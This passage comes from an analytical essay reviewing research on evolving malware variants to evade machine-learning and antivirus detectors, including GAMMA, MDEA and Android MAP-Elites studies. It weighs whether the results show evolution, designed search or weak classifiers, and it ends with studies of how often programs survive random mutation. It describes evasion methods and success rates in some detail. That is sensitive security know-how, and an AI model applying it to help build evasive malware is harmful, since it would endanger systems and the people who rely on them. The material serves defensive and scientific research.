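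Dropping the sandbox saves time, though perhaps less than Demetrio and colleagues claim. They say that GAMMA makes 1,400 queries in the roughly four minutes that AIMED needs for 100. At the 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per query that they measured, four minutes is enough for only 270 to 400. The method also has no effect on a detector that watches a program run, since the additions do nothing during execution. *Evaluating Endpoint Detection Robustness* (2026) does apply the approach to detectors of that kind, and reports measurable gaps in both signature-based and behaviour-based detection.

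### MDEA and its "dead species"

In *MDEA*, Wang and Miikkulainen (2020) evolved malicious files as training data to improve a detector. They collected 7,371 malicious and 6,917 benign Windows programs and trained MalConv, a neural network, on them. They then used an evolutionary search to alter the malicious files that the network detected. Each individual in the population was a sequence of changes drawn from ten permitted kinds, and its fitness was the network's output for the altered file, with higher values meaning more benign. The researchers added the files that evaded detection to the training set, retrained the network and repeated the process.

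After ten rounds, which took about 12 days, detection accuracy had risen from 90% to 93%. As a control, the researchers retrained the network on files with random changes, and its accuracy never rose above 91.2%. Random changes may therefore account for about 1.2 points of the gain, and selection for the rest. If the accuracies refer to the tenth of the files used as a validation set, the difference between training on evolved files and training on randomly changed ones is about 26 files out of 1,429. Wang and Miikkulainen list a proper analysis of random changes as future work. They also consulted their development set repeatedly, and the extra set they kept to check for overfitting held only 100 files, all malicious, so they could not use it to detect a rise in false alarms.

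As Louthánová and colleagues point out, MDEA did not test whether its files still worked, although AIMED had done so a year earlier. This may not matter much for MDEA's stated purpose, because training on a broken file can still teach a network to ignore a misleading feature. But it means the experiment shows little about evolvability, since an unknown share of the files that the network rated as benign may no longer have run.

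MDEA's most interesting result for evolvability is that some lines of descent get stuck at poor solutions. Some of the permitted changes remove or overwrite something in the file and so cannot be undone. A line that makes such a change early, before the search has found what works, loses access to many later possibilities. Wang and Miikkulainen call these lines "dead species", although the lines keep producing offspring. A detector retrained on those offspring ends up clearly less accurate. The researchers suspected the same cause behind a dip in accuracy at the fourth round.

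Unlike the broken variants in the PDF experiment, a dead species can still have a respectable score, but it can no longer improve. Selecting on the current score doesn't reveal that loss until it is too late. Wang and Miikkulainen responded by making the irreversible changes rare. This raised average accuracy by one percentage point, but they say it only delayed the problem.

Irreversibility may not be the whole explanation. In the paper's pseudocode, the program applies each sequence of changes to the original file, so a mutation that removed the irreversible step from the sequence should let the lineage recover. Always choosing the best individuals as parents may have left too little variety for that to happen.

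It is also unclear how much evolved files help defenders in general. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, notes that few studies have trained detectors on them, and that existing evaluations use the same attack to make both the training and test files. These evaluations therefore do not show whether the detector would cope with a different attack. Rullo also argues that a search for evasive files cannot guarantee a varied set, or even a single success, because picking whatever works best tends to narrow the range of changes.

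### Breeding for variety in Android apps

Kehinde Babaagba and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University have worked on this problem of variety since about 2019, using malicious Android apps. In *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Metamorphic Malware Using MAP-Elites*, Babaagba, Tan and Hart sorted variants into a grid of 400 cells by how similar their code and behaviour were to the seed's. Each cell keeps only its best variant, whereas the usual search keeps the best variants overall. A plant breeder might similarly keep the sweetest apple of every size and colour.

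The score was the share of 63 antivirus engines that detected the variant. This is finer than the score in an earlier Android study by Aydogan and Sen, which used eight engines and so had only nine possible values. The grid method filled 50 cells from one seed and 44 from another, while 30 runs of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm filled 12 and 14. Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, because each ordinary run contributed only its best variant, so 30 runs could fill at most 30 cells. The grid method's most evasive variants were no better than the ordinary algorithm's. For one seed, both methods reduced detection from 60% of engines to 28%. For the other, the ordinary algorithm reached 6% and the grid method 18%.

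The oracle in this study checked only that a variant compiled and ran. This is a weakness because the grid reserves places for variants that behave differently from the seed, so an app that ran but no longer did anything harmful could be kept for being unusually different.

Later versions changed the fitness function. Babaagba and Wylie (2023), in *An Evolutionary based Generative Adversarial Network Inspired Approach to Defeating Metamorphic Malware*, combined detection, behaviour and code structure in a weighted sum and gave the worst possible value to any variant that did not run. They used mutation alone because recombining two parents produced apps that would not run. Their variants evaded 63% of the engines on average. Babaagba, Wylie and colleagues (2024) used a multi-objective search and reported evasion rates of 60% to 73%. Murali et al. (2023) tried a related system, MAGE, on a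 COM infector. Its fitness function rewards variants for differing from the rest of their population.

The group's fullest account, *Mitigating Metamorphic Malware Through Adversarial Learning Techniques* (2026), covers three families of malicious app and adds a comparison with random search, in which each variant receives one random change and changes do not accumulate. The figures below show the share of the 63 engines that failed to detect the app.

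| App family | Original | Random change, median | Evolved, medians for three fitness functions | Evolved, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dougalek | 40.3% | 58.5% | 62.1% to 69.4% | 72% |
| DroidKungFu | 65% | 63.1% | 73.2% to 87.3% | 94% |
| GGTracker | 38.3% | 61.4% | 61.4% to 66% | 73.3% |

The headline figure of 94% is for a family that 65% of the engines missed to begin with. For Dougalek and GGTracker, a single random change produced most of the gain, and evolution added 0 to 11 percentage points. DroidKungFu is better evidence for cumulative selection, because random changes didn't help and evolved variants gained 8 to 22 points over the original.

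Each run used one of three fitness functions, which rewarded low detection, unfamiliar behaviour or unfamiliar code. Rewarding either kind of unfamiliarity also produced evasive variants, even though the engines' verdicts did not affect selection in those runs. Similarly, in the PDF experiment, files that evolved against Hidost often evaded PDFrate as well.

This study also used a stricter oracle, a sandbox that looked for malicious behaviour. The paper describes this check as part of the search, which gave the worst fitness to any variant that failed. But it also reports that the researchers checked the results afterwards and found that at least 70% of the runs had produced a variant that was still malicious. If the check during the search had been reliable, that figure should have been 100%. In some settings, then, up to 30% of runs may have ended with an app that ran but had lost its harmful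 behaviour, or did not show it in the sandbox.

The variants did seem to help as training material. Babaagba, Tan and Hart (2020) found in *Improving Classification of Metamorphic Malware* that five kinds of classifier became considerably better at detecting new variants after training on evolved ones. This finding fits MDEA's result, and Rullo's question about unfamiliar attacks applies to it too.

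### Evolution compared with other kinds of search

Evolution is one of several ways to choose the changes. Gradient methods need access to a neural network's internals to calculate which changes would lower its score fastest. Reinforcement learning trains a program on many files, rewarding it for changes that lead to evasion, until it can pick promising changes for a new file. GAMMA's evolutionary search needs neither that access nor training, but it starts from scratch with each file.

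In the comparison by Louthánová and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning system called Gym-malware did better than GAMMA and two gradient methods, evading antivirus products 44.11% of the time on average. Evasion rates depend heavily on the target. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites another reinforcement-learning system that evaded a decision-tree classifier with 68.64% of its files and MalConv with 13.32%.

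*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) cites tests by the developers of MalwareTotal, a newer reinforcement-learning system. MalwareTotal evaded a widely used decision-tree classifier 98.67% of the time, compared with 76.52% for an older reinforcement-learning system and 74.26% for GAMMA. Against two commercial products, MalwareTotal succeeded more than 92% of the time and GAMMA less than 18%. But MalwareTotal also had the largest range of permitted changes of all the systems that Košťál and Jureček used, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the search method.

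In their own tests, Košťál and Jureček found that GAMMA was effective against the older classifier but enlarged files the most, by more than 1,000% on average in one collection. All the systems had trouble evading a classifier trained on the newer EMBER2024 data, and most of the leading antivirus products resisted the attacks well. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered files still worked, and they caution that comparing the systems was not their main aim.

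Random choice again performs surprisingly well. Košťál and Jureček report that Gym-malware, in its developers' tests, beat random picks from the same set of changes by only about two percentage points. On one collection, files modified by Gym-malware reduced the median number of antivirus engines that raised an alarm from 54 to 26, but random picks reduced it further, to 16.

The set of permitted changes can matter much more than that. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) applied a genetic algorithm to Linux programs, using different subsets of changes and source material. The best versions evaded detection 67.74% of the time, several did so less than 4% of the time, and one never did. That difference came from choices the designers made before any selection took place. The table lists what designers supplied in the main experiments.

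| Experiment | Starting point | Source of variation | Score | Test of function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagle worm, 2009 | Random lists of known values | Library of values for 14 attributes | Resemblance to known variants | None; matches with held-out variants and antivirus labels instead |
| Web pages, 2016 (plan only) | Malicious pages | Script parts from benign pages, hand-written rules | Classifier's verdict | Sandbox check for the seed's essential behaviour |
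| AIMED, 2019 | Detected Windows malware | Fixed set of changes | Classifier's result | Sandbox run |
| GAMMA, 2020 | Windows malware | 75 pieces of benign content | Classifier's score plus a charge for size | None; added content never runs |
| MDEA, 2020 | Detected Windows malware | Ten kinds of change, some irreversible | Neural network's output | None |
| Android grid | One malicious app per family | Three kinds of change | Share of 63 engines that detect the app, compared within each cell | App must run |
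| Android, 2026 | One malicious app per family | Three kinds of change | Detection, behaviour or code structure, in separate runs | App must run; sandbox check for malicious behaviour |

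## Three readings of the results

The designers of these experiments supplied a great deal before the first random change. How much evolution explains is therefore open to dispute, and the literature supports at least three readings. On the evolution reading, the results show that ordinary software can adapt through random change and selection. On the search reading, a designer set a problem and a program searched for the answer. On the detector reading, the results are mainly about the classifiers, which had learned such shallow features that almost any method would have beaten them.

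### The evolution reading

Noreen and colleagues wrote that many virus experts considered "true evolution" in malware a myth. In the Bagle study, they set out to show that a virus's behaviour could evolve. They also denied that they were solving an ordinary optimisation problem, because in their view there is no such thing as the fittest malware.

Their main argument rests on the offspring that matched held-out variants of Bagle. Programmers had written those variants, and the search produced the same designs by a different process.

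Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) made a bolder claim in *Entry for the 2009 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results*, their submission to a competition for automated methods that match human achievements. They wrote that the random starting population contained only a few valid samples, while at least 41% of the final one was "guaranteed legitimate" malware, and that the new samples had "significantly different functionality" from the old. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the 41% appears to be the share of evolved files that Symantec's product labelled as malware of any kind, including the 14% that it identified as a different virus.

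Iliopoulos and colleagues made a more careful case on theoretical grounds. They accepted the usual objection that code is brittle for the machine code of ordinary PCs, which tolerates random changes to only a fraction of a percent of the code. In languages built for artificial life, such as Tierra's, several percent to several tens of percent of changes leave a working program. Work on those languages suggests that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are neutral. Iliopoulos and colleagues thought ordinary software could come closer to this range if the unit of change were a finished piece of working code, because adding such a piece is much less likely to break a program than altering single instructions.

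They also answered the objection that evolution takes too long. In a laboratory experiment, a strain of *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. They estimated that computer viruses could go through as many generations in weeks. With enough neutral change and something in the environment to exploit, they argued, complex adaptive behaviour would become "an expected result rather than an improbability".

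Friedberg's failure and Koza's success at evolving programs had suggested that how easily random changes break a program depends heavily on how it is represented. The PDF experiment seems to partly confirm this, since it changed whole objects at a time and its search succeeded with every seed. If representation does matter this much, software could still evolve even though random changes to machine code nearly always break it.

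### The search reading

Long before these experiments, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford compared the viruses then in circulation with nine properties associated with life, in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994). They fit some of these well, such as carrying a description of themselves. But he concluded that "No computer viruses evolve as we commonly use the term". He explained that evolving implies a change in function or attributes, and the viruses that disguised themselves differently in every copy changed only in structure.

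Spafford knew that many viruses existed in several versions, some in more than a dozen. But programmers had made these versions to get past antivirus software or to do a different kind of damage. He acknowledged the objection that living things also change through outside causes, such as background radiation, but thought the cases still differed because programmers were the only source of change to computer viruses.

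That last claim does not quite fit evolutionary search, where no person picks the individual change, but much of the rest does. Spafford called the pattern of alteration in self-disguising viruses "ultimately a human product", and in the PDF experiment people chose both the kinds of change and the benign files that supplied the new material. He also doubted that even a real virus reproduces itself, since the computer does the copying. If a virus counts as self-reproducing, he said, then so do the blueprints for a photocopier, because someone could follow them to build a machine that copies blueprints. The case for calling the PDF variants self-reproducing is even weaker, since the search program made every copy.

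Spafford thought that someone could conceivably write a virus that evolves, but he expected it to be far larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system. The laboratory experiments avoided this problem by keeping the machinery for evolution outside the evolving file. Xu and colleagues needed a search program, a classifier and a desktop computer running 16 virtual machines to vary, score, test and copy a single PDF. This suggests that Spafford was roughly right about how much machinery is needed.

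Thomas Ray, the creator of Tierra, made the point more generally. In *Genetic Algorithms* (1997), he observed that the software in a genetic algorithm controls the form of the solution, the fitness function, the kinds of genetic change and the method of copying. He called this "total control" and insisted that a genetic algorithm "absolutely does not use natural selection". According to Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, this matters because self-copying organisms can find ways to exploit one another that no designer would have thought of. They in effect set their own standards of fitness, whereas under artificial selection the designer sets them.

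Luo (2026) raises a similar objection in *Whetstones*, a report on an experiment in which malware and a detector adapt to each other. Luo objects that earlier studies pit adaptive malware against a single detector that never responds, and that fitness in those studies is "a number the experimenters compute, not an outcome the environment delivers". A PDF variant left descendants only because a program measured and ranked it, whereas a rabbit that outruns foxes leaves more young whether or not anybody measures its speed. Luo adds that nobody has observed self-evolving malware succeeding at scale outside the laboratory.

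The search reading is weaker when it relies on the designer having supplied a working seed and a set of changes unlikely to break it. Ray also wrote Tierra's first organism by hand, in 80 instructions, and designed its language to tolerate mutation. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, argues that even Tierra's famous parasites appeared because particular features of the system and of the first organism made them easy to evolve. If supplying such things ruled out evolution, Tierra would not count as evolution either. The better argument for the search reading is that the malware researchers controlled selection and copying themselves, whereas Ray left both to the organisms.

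### The detector reading

Xu and colleagues drew their conclusions about classifiers, and a crude search was enough for that. They called their method "essentially a random search algorithm" and noted that it often produced broken files. They suggested that a better version would learn which changes tend to work.

Xu and colleagues blamed the 500 successes on superficial features. They thought that probably none of the features used by PDFrate or Hidost was robust, because none marked an intrinsic difference between harmful and harmless documents. On this view, we learn little about the files from the successes. If a lock opens to almost any key, someone trying keys at random will soon get in, and we need not suppose that the keys have adapted to the lock.

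The results on random change in the previous section support this view, since a single unselected change sometimes did nearly as well as many rounds of selection. But the claim that almost any search would have worked goes further than Xu and colleagues, who wrote that their method depends on finding good kinds of change and an appropriate fitness function. The classifier's weakness alone also does not easily explain why a hundred of their seeds needed long sequences of changes to get past PDFrate.

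### Where the readings are compatible

A reader could accept much of all three readings. Xu and colleagues called their method a "directed search" and, in the next paragraph, said that it modelled Darwinian selection. These descriptions are compatible because breeding is directed and is still evolution, a kind Boudry calls domesticated.

*The Selfish Machine* suggests another way to reconcile the two. It uses Godfrey-Smith's scheme, which arranges cases of natural selection from typical to marginal along several dimensions, such as how accurately things are copied and how smoothly fitness changes with small mutations. *The Selfish Machine* counts computer viruses as a marginal case because, although the most infectious ones survive, people wrote them and they often do not mutate. The laboratory files mutated constantly, but they are marginal because they did not copy themselves.

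Noreen and colleagues and Spafford also largely agreed about what evolution is, and both required more than a change in structure. This is a problem for the evolution reading. The oracle in the PDF experiment rejected any variant whose recorded behaviour differed from the seed's, so the most successful experiment in the literature could not have produced evolution in their sense. A defender of that reading can either accept adaptation in appearance as evolution or rely on the Bagle experiment, where nobody ran the evolved programs to see what they did. Spafford's definition is a little broader, because it includes a change in "function or attributes", and Bagle's 14 attributes did vary.

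The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the successes are due to a capacity of the files, the designer's choices or the weakness of the classifiers. Each explanation implies something about what would happen if one part of the experiment were changed.

### Five questions on which they part

The parts to vary are the changes, the oracle and the score. Two further questions are whether the outcome contains anything new and what happens when the detector is no longer fixed. None of the writers above gave a full list of predictions, but most of the predictions in the table follow from what they wrote.

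| Question | Evolution reading | Search reading | Detector reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many random changes does a program survive? | A sizeable share, even of changes that no designer has screened for safety | Almost none, unless the designer has screened them | No particular share, as long as the parts that the classifier measures can change |
| What does the oracle contribute? | It removes failures, as death does; most populations would last without stored copies to restart from | It holds the function in place; without it the function is soon lost | It shows that the evasive files are genuine, but has little effect on how easily the classifier fails |
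| What does the score contribute? | A basis for selection, which builds up gains that unselected changes cannot; bare survival would also serve | The direction of the search, which fails without it | Little, since unselected changes do nearly as well |
| Did anything new arise? | Yes, or it would with more time, including abilities that nobody supplied | Only new arrangements of what the designer supplied | Nothing new was needed |
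| What happens when the detector responds? | The files go on adapting | Progress stops once the supplied changes run out, until the designer adds more | Evasion continues while the features stay shallow and ends when they capture the harm itself |

Estimates of how often a program survives a random change vary widely. Ray wrote that for the machine languages of real computers the ratio of working programs to possible ones is "virtually zero", and Spafford thought that few viruses contained any code to spare. If half a percent of random changes leave a program working, a search that keeps each working copy and builds on it will need about 200 tries per step, or 2,000 for ten steps. If 30% of changes are harmless, ten steps will take about 33 tries. One run of the PDF experiment allowed 960 variants, so at the lower rate it would usually have failed to accumulate even ten harmless changes,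 whether or not any of them helped. A fair measurement must include changes that nobody has screened, because a method like GAMMA is designed to add only material that never runs, so nearly every change it makes should be harmless.

These sums hold only if something discards the broken copies. In nature death does this, without any record of how the organism is supposed to behave. To see how much the oracle contributes, an experimenter could keep it but remove the stored copies of the seed and of earlier good variants, then count how many populations die out. Removing the oracle is a harsher test, and its results are harder to interpret. The classifier might pass many more files, but it would be right to call them benign if they no longer do any harm.

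To test how much the score matters, one could compare a search that uses the graded number, one that uses only the verdict, and one that makes random changes with no selection. Xu and colleagues expected that hiding or blurring the scores would make their search much harder and perhaps infeasible. The search reading implies the same, although Xu and colleagues also made the best case for the detector reading. A bare verdict is closer to natural selection, since an animal lives or dies without receiving a score. If populations could adapt over many rounds on verdicts alone, that would considerably strengthen the evolution reading, but if they succeeded within a round or two, the classifier's weakness would be the simpler explanation.

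Novelty is harder to test because people disagree about what would count. Even with only five values for each of the 14 attributes, the library in the Bagle study would allow about six billion combinations, nearly all of them describing programs nobody had written. But searching those combinations could not produce a value missing from the library or a fifteenth attribute. Taylor makes a similar distinction, reserving the word "creative" for changes that give organisms a new way of dealing with their surroundings, such as the evolution of flight. He writes that when the designer defines fitness in advance, a population generally moves to the peak set by that definition and stays there.

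Most of the experiments were designed without a detector that adapts to the malware. Xu and colleagues assumed that the classifier's operator would not adapt it to the submitted variants. In their competition entry, Noreen and colleagues proposed an engine in which viruses and antivirus products would evolve together. If software can evolve, its capacity to do so should show most clearly in such an engine, because each improvement in the detector would give the files something new to adapt to.

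Coevolution still involves a designer, however. Taylor describes an experiment in which Hillis evolved programs for sorting lists of numbers alongside the lists that tested them. The programs gained fitness by sorting correctly, and the lists gained fitness when the programs failed to sort them. The resulting programs were better and faster than those evolved against a fixed set of lists. But Hillis had specified the contest, and neither the programs nor the lists could evolve a different one. Ray (1996) gave the intermediate grade of "partial" natural selection to a system in which virtual creatures competed for possession of a block. The goal was fixed, but each creature's success depended on what its rival did. A malware search against a detector that responds to it might earn the same grade.

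Retraining the detector on evasive files while keeping the same features does little to separate the evolution reading from the detector reading, because both allow that the search may find further weaknesses of the same kind. Switching to features that no one can change without disrupting the attack would be a better test. If Xu and colleagues are right, evasion should then stop, but if the files have a real capacity to evolve, some variants should eventually do harm in another way, provided that the oracle accepts a change in behaviour.

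## How many random changes a program survives

Two research groups have given very different estimates of how often ordinary software survives a random change. In 2011, Iliopoulos and colleagues put the rate at a fraction of a percent for ordinary machine code, against an ideal of 10% to 40%, which would make such software far too brittle to evolve. Two years later, Schulte and colleagues reported in a journal article that an average of 36.8% of random changes to 22 existing programs were neutral, near the top of the ideal range, and that no program had a rate below 21.2%. A difference in machines doesn't fully explain the gap, because Iliopoulos and colleagues were writing about x86, the instruction set of most PCs, and half of Schulte and colleagues' measurements were also on x86 code.

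### Copying, deleting and swapping

Schulte and colleagues worked with each program both as C source code, stored as a tree of statements, and as assembly code, the human-readable list of processor instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Each random change copied a statement or instruction to another place, deleted one, or swapped two, but never wrote new code. The researchers then ran the altered program on its tests.

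They took two precautions against overstating a program's robustness, the share of changes that were neutral. They altered only code that the tests ran, since a change to untested code would nearly always look harmless. When several changes to the source led to the same optimised assembly code, they counted those changes as one.

Across at least 200 variants for each kind of change, programs survived an average of 33.9% of changes to source code and 39.6% of changes to assembly code. Rates varied between programs, especially in assembly code, where they ranged from 21.2% for a merge sort to 90.4% for some image-handling software. The 21.2% minimum applies only to the main set of measurements. In a further test on sorting programs compiled from other languages, a quicksort written in OCaml survived 11.4% of changes.

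### The source of the machine-code figure

Iliopoulos and colleagues cite *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (Ofria, Adami and Collier, 2002) for both numbers. Adami co-wrote both papers, but the earlier one contains no measurement of x86. Its closest result is for Redcode, the language of Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Ofria and colleagues adapted Redcode to Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, and found that over 99.7% of mutations to executed code were harmful and nearly all the rest were neutral. After the first 70 generations, no mutation in 100 trials was beneficial, and the populations went on for at least 2,000 generations without adapting significantly.

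Following Ray, Ofria and colleagues blame the way Redcode is written. Each instruction has arguments, numbers that specify what it acts on, and when an instruction and its arguments mutate independently, the combination rarely makes sense. x86 instructions also take arguments, which may be why Iliopoulos and colleagues applied the figure to x86. That was a reasonable guess in 2011, but Schulte and colleagues' direct measurements do not support it.

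The ideal range of 10% to 40% is also hard to trace. No such requirement appears in the text of the 2002 paper, and the range may come from its graph of how robust populations became after evolving. Populations don't necessarily need that much robustness at the start. The hand-written ancestor in those trials had a robustness of only 0.5%, which Ofria and colleagues attributed to "clumsy human design", yet its descendants adapted. The Redcode programs were about as fragile but made no progress, so the initial share of neutral changes did not decide which populations would evolve.

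Those populations had 3,600 members, 75 times as many as in the PDF experiment, and far more time. A large population can lose nearly all its mutants and still improve if a few good ones turn up. A search limited to 960 variants has a much greater need for a program that often still works after a random change.

### One program in five forms

Schulte's dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, contains the most useful test of how much the representation matters. The test took four sorting programs written in C, stored each in five forms and applied 1,000 random changes to each form, again by copying, deleting and swapping. The averages were as follows.

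| Form of the program | Neutral changes |
|---|---|
| Source code, as a tree made with the Clang tools | 3.1% |
| Source code, as a simplified tree made with the CIL toolkit | 21.0% |
| The compiler's intermediate code | 35.1% |
| Assembly code | 35.2% |
| Compiled executable | 15.8% |

The programs in every row did the same job, but the highest rate is eleven times the lowest. The dissertation acknowledges that the Clang figure may reflect immature tools more than anything about source code. The drop from assembly code to executables has a clearer cause. An executable refers to places within itself by number, so a change that moves code can leave those numbers wrong. Assembly code refers to the same places by name, and other software works out the numbers after the change. The PDF experiment had similar protection because its program rebuilt the index each time it altered a file.

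Even the rate for executables is about fifty times the 0.3% or less that Ofria and colleagues found for Redcode, and falls within the supposed ideal range. Schulte's dissertation concludes that evolution can work on x86 assembly code, contrary to what the virus researchers thought. In one application, an evolutionary search cut the energy use of a set of benchmark programs by 20% compared with the best publicly available compiler optimisations.

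Four short sorting programs are a small sample, and the exact figures depend on the procedure. The same four algorithms averaged 24.6% in assembly code in the earlier study, not 35.2%, and were slightly more robust as source code than as assembly code. More importantly, none of these studies altered random bits or bytes. Even the changes to executables moved whole instructions, so Iliopoulos and colleagues could be right about random bit or byte changes.

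### How much depends on the kind of change

In *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019), Harrand, Allier and colleagues repeated Schulte and colleagues' experiment with different tools on six widely used Java libraries. Of 180,207 variants, 98,225 compiled and 23,445 passed all the tests. Harrand and colleagues give the neutral rate as 23.9%, and describe this as the same order of magnitude as Schulte and colleagues' 33.9% for source code. But they left out variants that failed to compile. Schulte and colleagues counted those as broken, which would make the Java rate 13%. Harrand and colleagues also restricted their changes to make success more likely, for instance by inserting a statement only where its variables had matching types, so the gap between the two results is wider than these rates show.

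The rate of neutral changes varied with the type of change. Among variants that compiled, adding a statement was neutral 52% of the time, deleting one 22% and replacing one 15%. The rate also varied by location. When the researchers grouped locations in the code by how many tests covered them, the typical location in most groups allowed no neutral changes. A program with an average robustness of 24% can therefore have many parts that tolerate few or no changes and a few that tolerate many.

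Something similar may explain why seven of the 22 programs tested by Schulte and colleagues had a source-code robustness of exactly 33.3%. We would expect this if one of the three kinds of change (copying, deleting and swapping) were nearly always harmless and the other two nearly always harmful. It would be a strange coincidence if each kind had a different success rate in each program.

*Investigating the Evolvability of Web Page Load Time* (2018) collects other measurements, from about 30% for small Java programs to 68% and 89% for larger C++ ones, and notes that there are still few data points to compare. Because the results vary so much, a single figure for the robustness of software means little without a description of the changes.

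Schulte and colleagues wrote that a competent programmer could probably devise changes "capable of achieving any pre-set desired level of mutational robustness". They defended their use of copying, deleting and swapping as simple and general, which seems fair, since these changes require no knowledge of what the program is for. Harrand and colleagues later showed that a designer can easily raise the rate of neutral variants. After studying which parts of the code were flexible, they designed three changes that were more selective, such as replacing one data type with a compatible one. These produced neutral variants 58% to 73% of the time, and the variants still ran differently from the originals.

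### What counts as unchanged behaviour

Ofria and colleagues also used a stricter standard than Schulte and colleagues did. A program in Avida has to copy itself, and they counted a mutant as harmed if it did so more slowly than the original, because faster rivals would replace it. Schulte and colleagues counted a slower variant as neutral if it gave the right answers within a generous time limit. Some of the difference between 0.3% and 36.8% must come from this, but nobody has applied both standards to the same programs to measure how much.

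The strictness of the tests can greatly affect measured robustness. When Schulte and colleagues required only that a bubble sort program compile and run without crashing, its robustness was 84.8%, compared with about 27% when the tests checked that it sorted correctly.

They worried that their main result might also reflect poor tests, so they examined 35 neutral variants of the bubble sort by hand. All 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that never affected the result, and six did extra work. At least 29 were not strictly equivalent to the original, but no fair test of sorting could have rejected them. Robustness was also nearly 30% for programs with very thorough tests, compared with 44% for programs with ordinary tests. Weak tests may therefore inflate the average but do not account for all of it.

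Harrand and colleagues found that the number of tests covering a piece of code explained almost none of the variation in how often changes to it were neutral. They took this to suggest that some code is inherently flexible. One of their examples suggests more caution. A method in Gson, a Java library from Google, was supposed to convert its input into a form suitable for storage. They replaced its whole body with a line that returned the input unchanged. 624 tests ran the altered method about 6,000 times, and all of them passed. They classify this as optional functionality, but the altered method no longer did the conversion it was written to do.

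Software testers usually interpret such results in the opposite way to Schulte and colleagues. They change a program at random to check whether its tests detect the change, and a surviving variant suggests a gap in the tests. *Software Entropy* (2026) likewise treats a high survival rate among a program's variants as a sign of permissive tests, which it calls generally undesirable. Schulte and colleagues argue that most tasks have many correct solutions, and that tests strict enough to reject every variant would also reject good programs. Both views can be right about different variants. The bubble sorts that print extra spaces support Schulte and colleagues, while the Gson method supports the testers.

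### When neutral changes help

Neutral changes can help a search find an improvement that takes two steps. Suppose the improvement needs change A and then change B, each with a 1 in 100 chance of turning up on any try. If A alone is neutral and the search keeps it, finding A takes about 100 tries and finding B takes another 100, or 200 in all. If A alone breaks the program, both must turn up in the same try, which takes about 10,000 tries on average. Iliopoulos and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that neutral mutations give organisms time to discover useful traits.

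The search does have to keep changes that bring no immediate benefit. The eight-bit toy search would discard A, because it keeps only improvements.

Neutral changes can also be a waste of time. Take the toy's seed, 10111111, and add 92 bits that neither the oracle nor the detector reads. The share of neutral flips rises from 5 in 8 to 97 in 100, but the average number of tries needed to pass the detector rises from 6.3 to

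100/5 + 100/4 + 100/3 ≈ 78.

The longer string is more robust and evolves twelve times more slowly, because most flips now land where they have no effect. Something similar happened in Avida, where robustness rose with program length, largely because long programs carried code that did nothing. In one version of the language, programs could change length easily and lost useless code this way. They ended up less robust than programs in some other versions, but they had a head start in adapting.

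Schulte and colleagues found that neutral changes can add up to a large difference from the original program. They altered an insertion sort in assembly code 250 times, discarding every variant that failed the tests, and the remaining population still sorted correctly. The variants had also become more robust than the original, partly because they had gained instructions that did nothing. When the researchers barred variants from growing longer than the original, robustness rose only a little.

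To test whether neutral variants are useful, the same researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs. The existing tests did not detect these bugs, so the researchers wrote a new test for each one but kept it out of the search. They then produced 5,000 neutral variants of each program, each one change away from the original, and ran the new tests on them. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one variant passed a test that the original failed, even though nothing in the search favoured repairs.

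This is good evidence that harmless variation can become useful when the requirements change, but useful variants were rare. Of 55,000 variants, only 207 (about one in 270) repaired a bug, and together they repaired 12 of the 55 bugs. Raising the number of variants to 20,000 per program did not help. The repairs also restored behaviour that the programs had before the researchers damaged them. Few simply undid the damage, though, since only 3% changed the line that contained the bug and 88% worked by changing code more than five lines away.

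Each variant was a single change from the original, so the experiment could not show whether drifting further makes new solutions reachable. *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space* (Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) examined combinations of changes and also found repairs for bugs that the search had not tested for. The repairs that depended on beneficial interactions between mutations give some support to the two-step argument, but they made up only 4.63% of all repairs in these programs.

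The biological evidence is mixed as well. In his dissertation, Schulte notes that robustness directly slows evolution by making mutations less likely to have any effect, and that very large neutral networks can reduce evolvability, although he thinks large ones mostly help. Schulte and colleagues also cite work on evolving a robot's movements, in which long periods of neutral change did not measurably improve the population's ability to evolve.

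### Changes designed to be harmless

Each malware search restricted its random changes so that a high proportion would be harmless, though this did not always work. The PDF search moved complete objects, the Bagle search drew its settings from working variants, and GAMMA added only material that never runs. We can therefore learn little from their success about how ordinary programs, or even the same malware, would respond to unrestricted random changes in their machine code. Harmless changes are also not always good for later evolution, as MDEA's "dead species" illustrate.

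A language model can also supply changes that a program is likely to survive. In *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement*, Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025) tried this on five open-source Java projects, aiming to make them faster. They picked a block of code at random, asked a model for alternative versions and ran the project's tests on the result. For comparison, they made random edits that copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements.

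The random edits passed the tests 12% of the time, close to the 13% in Harrand and colleagues' much larger sample. Edits by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 77% of the time, those by the smaller model Mistral 31%, and those by the very small TinyDolphin 7%. Brownlee and colleagues chose these models in January 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones would achieve. But because all the edits were made to the same five projects, the figures show that the source of an edit can matter more than the program it changes.

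A higher pass rate came with less variety. Between 78% and 94% of the random edits were unique, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo the share was often below half and in one case only 3%. Some of the models' edits changed only comments or nothing at all, so they were bound to be neutral. Even so, when Brownlee and colleagues searched for faster code, the biggest improvement on every project came from a language model's edit.

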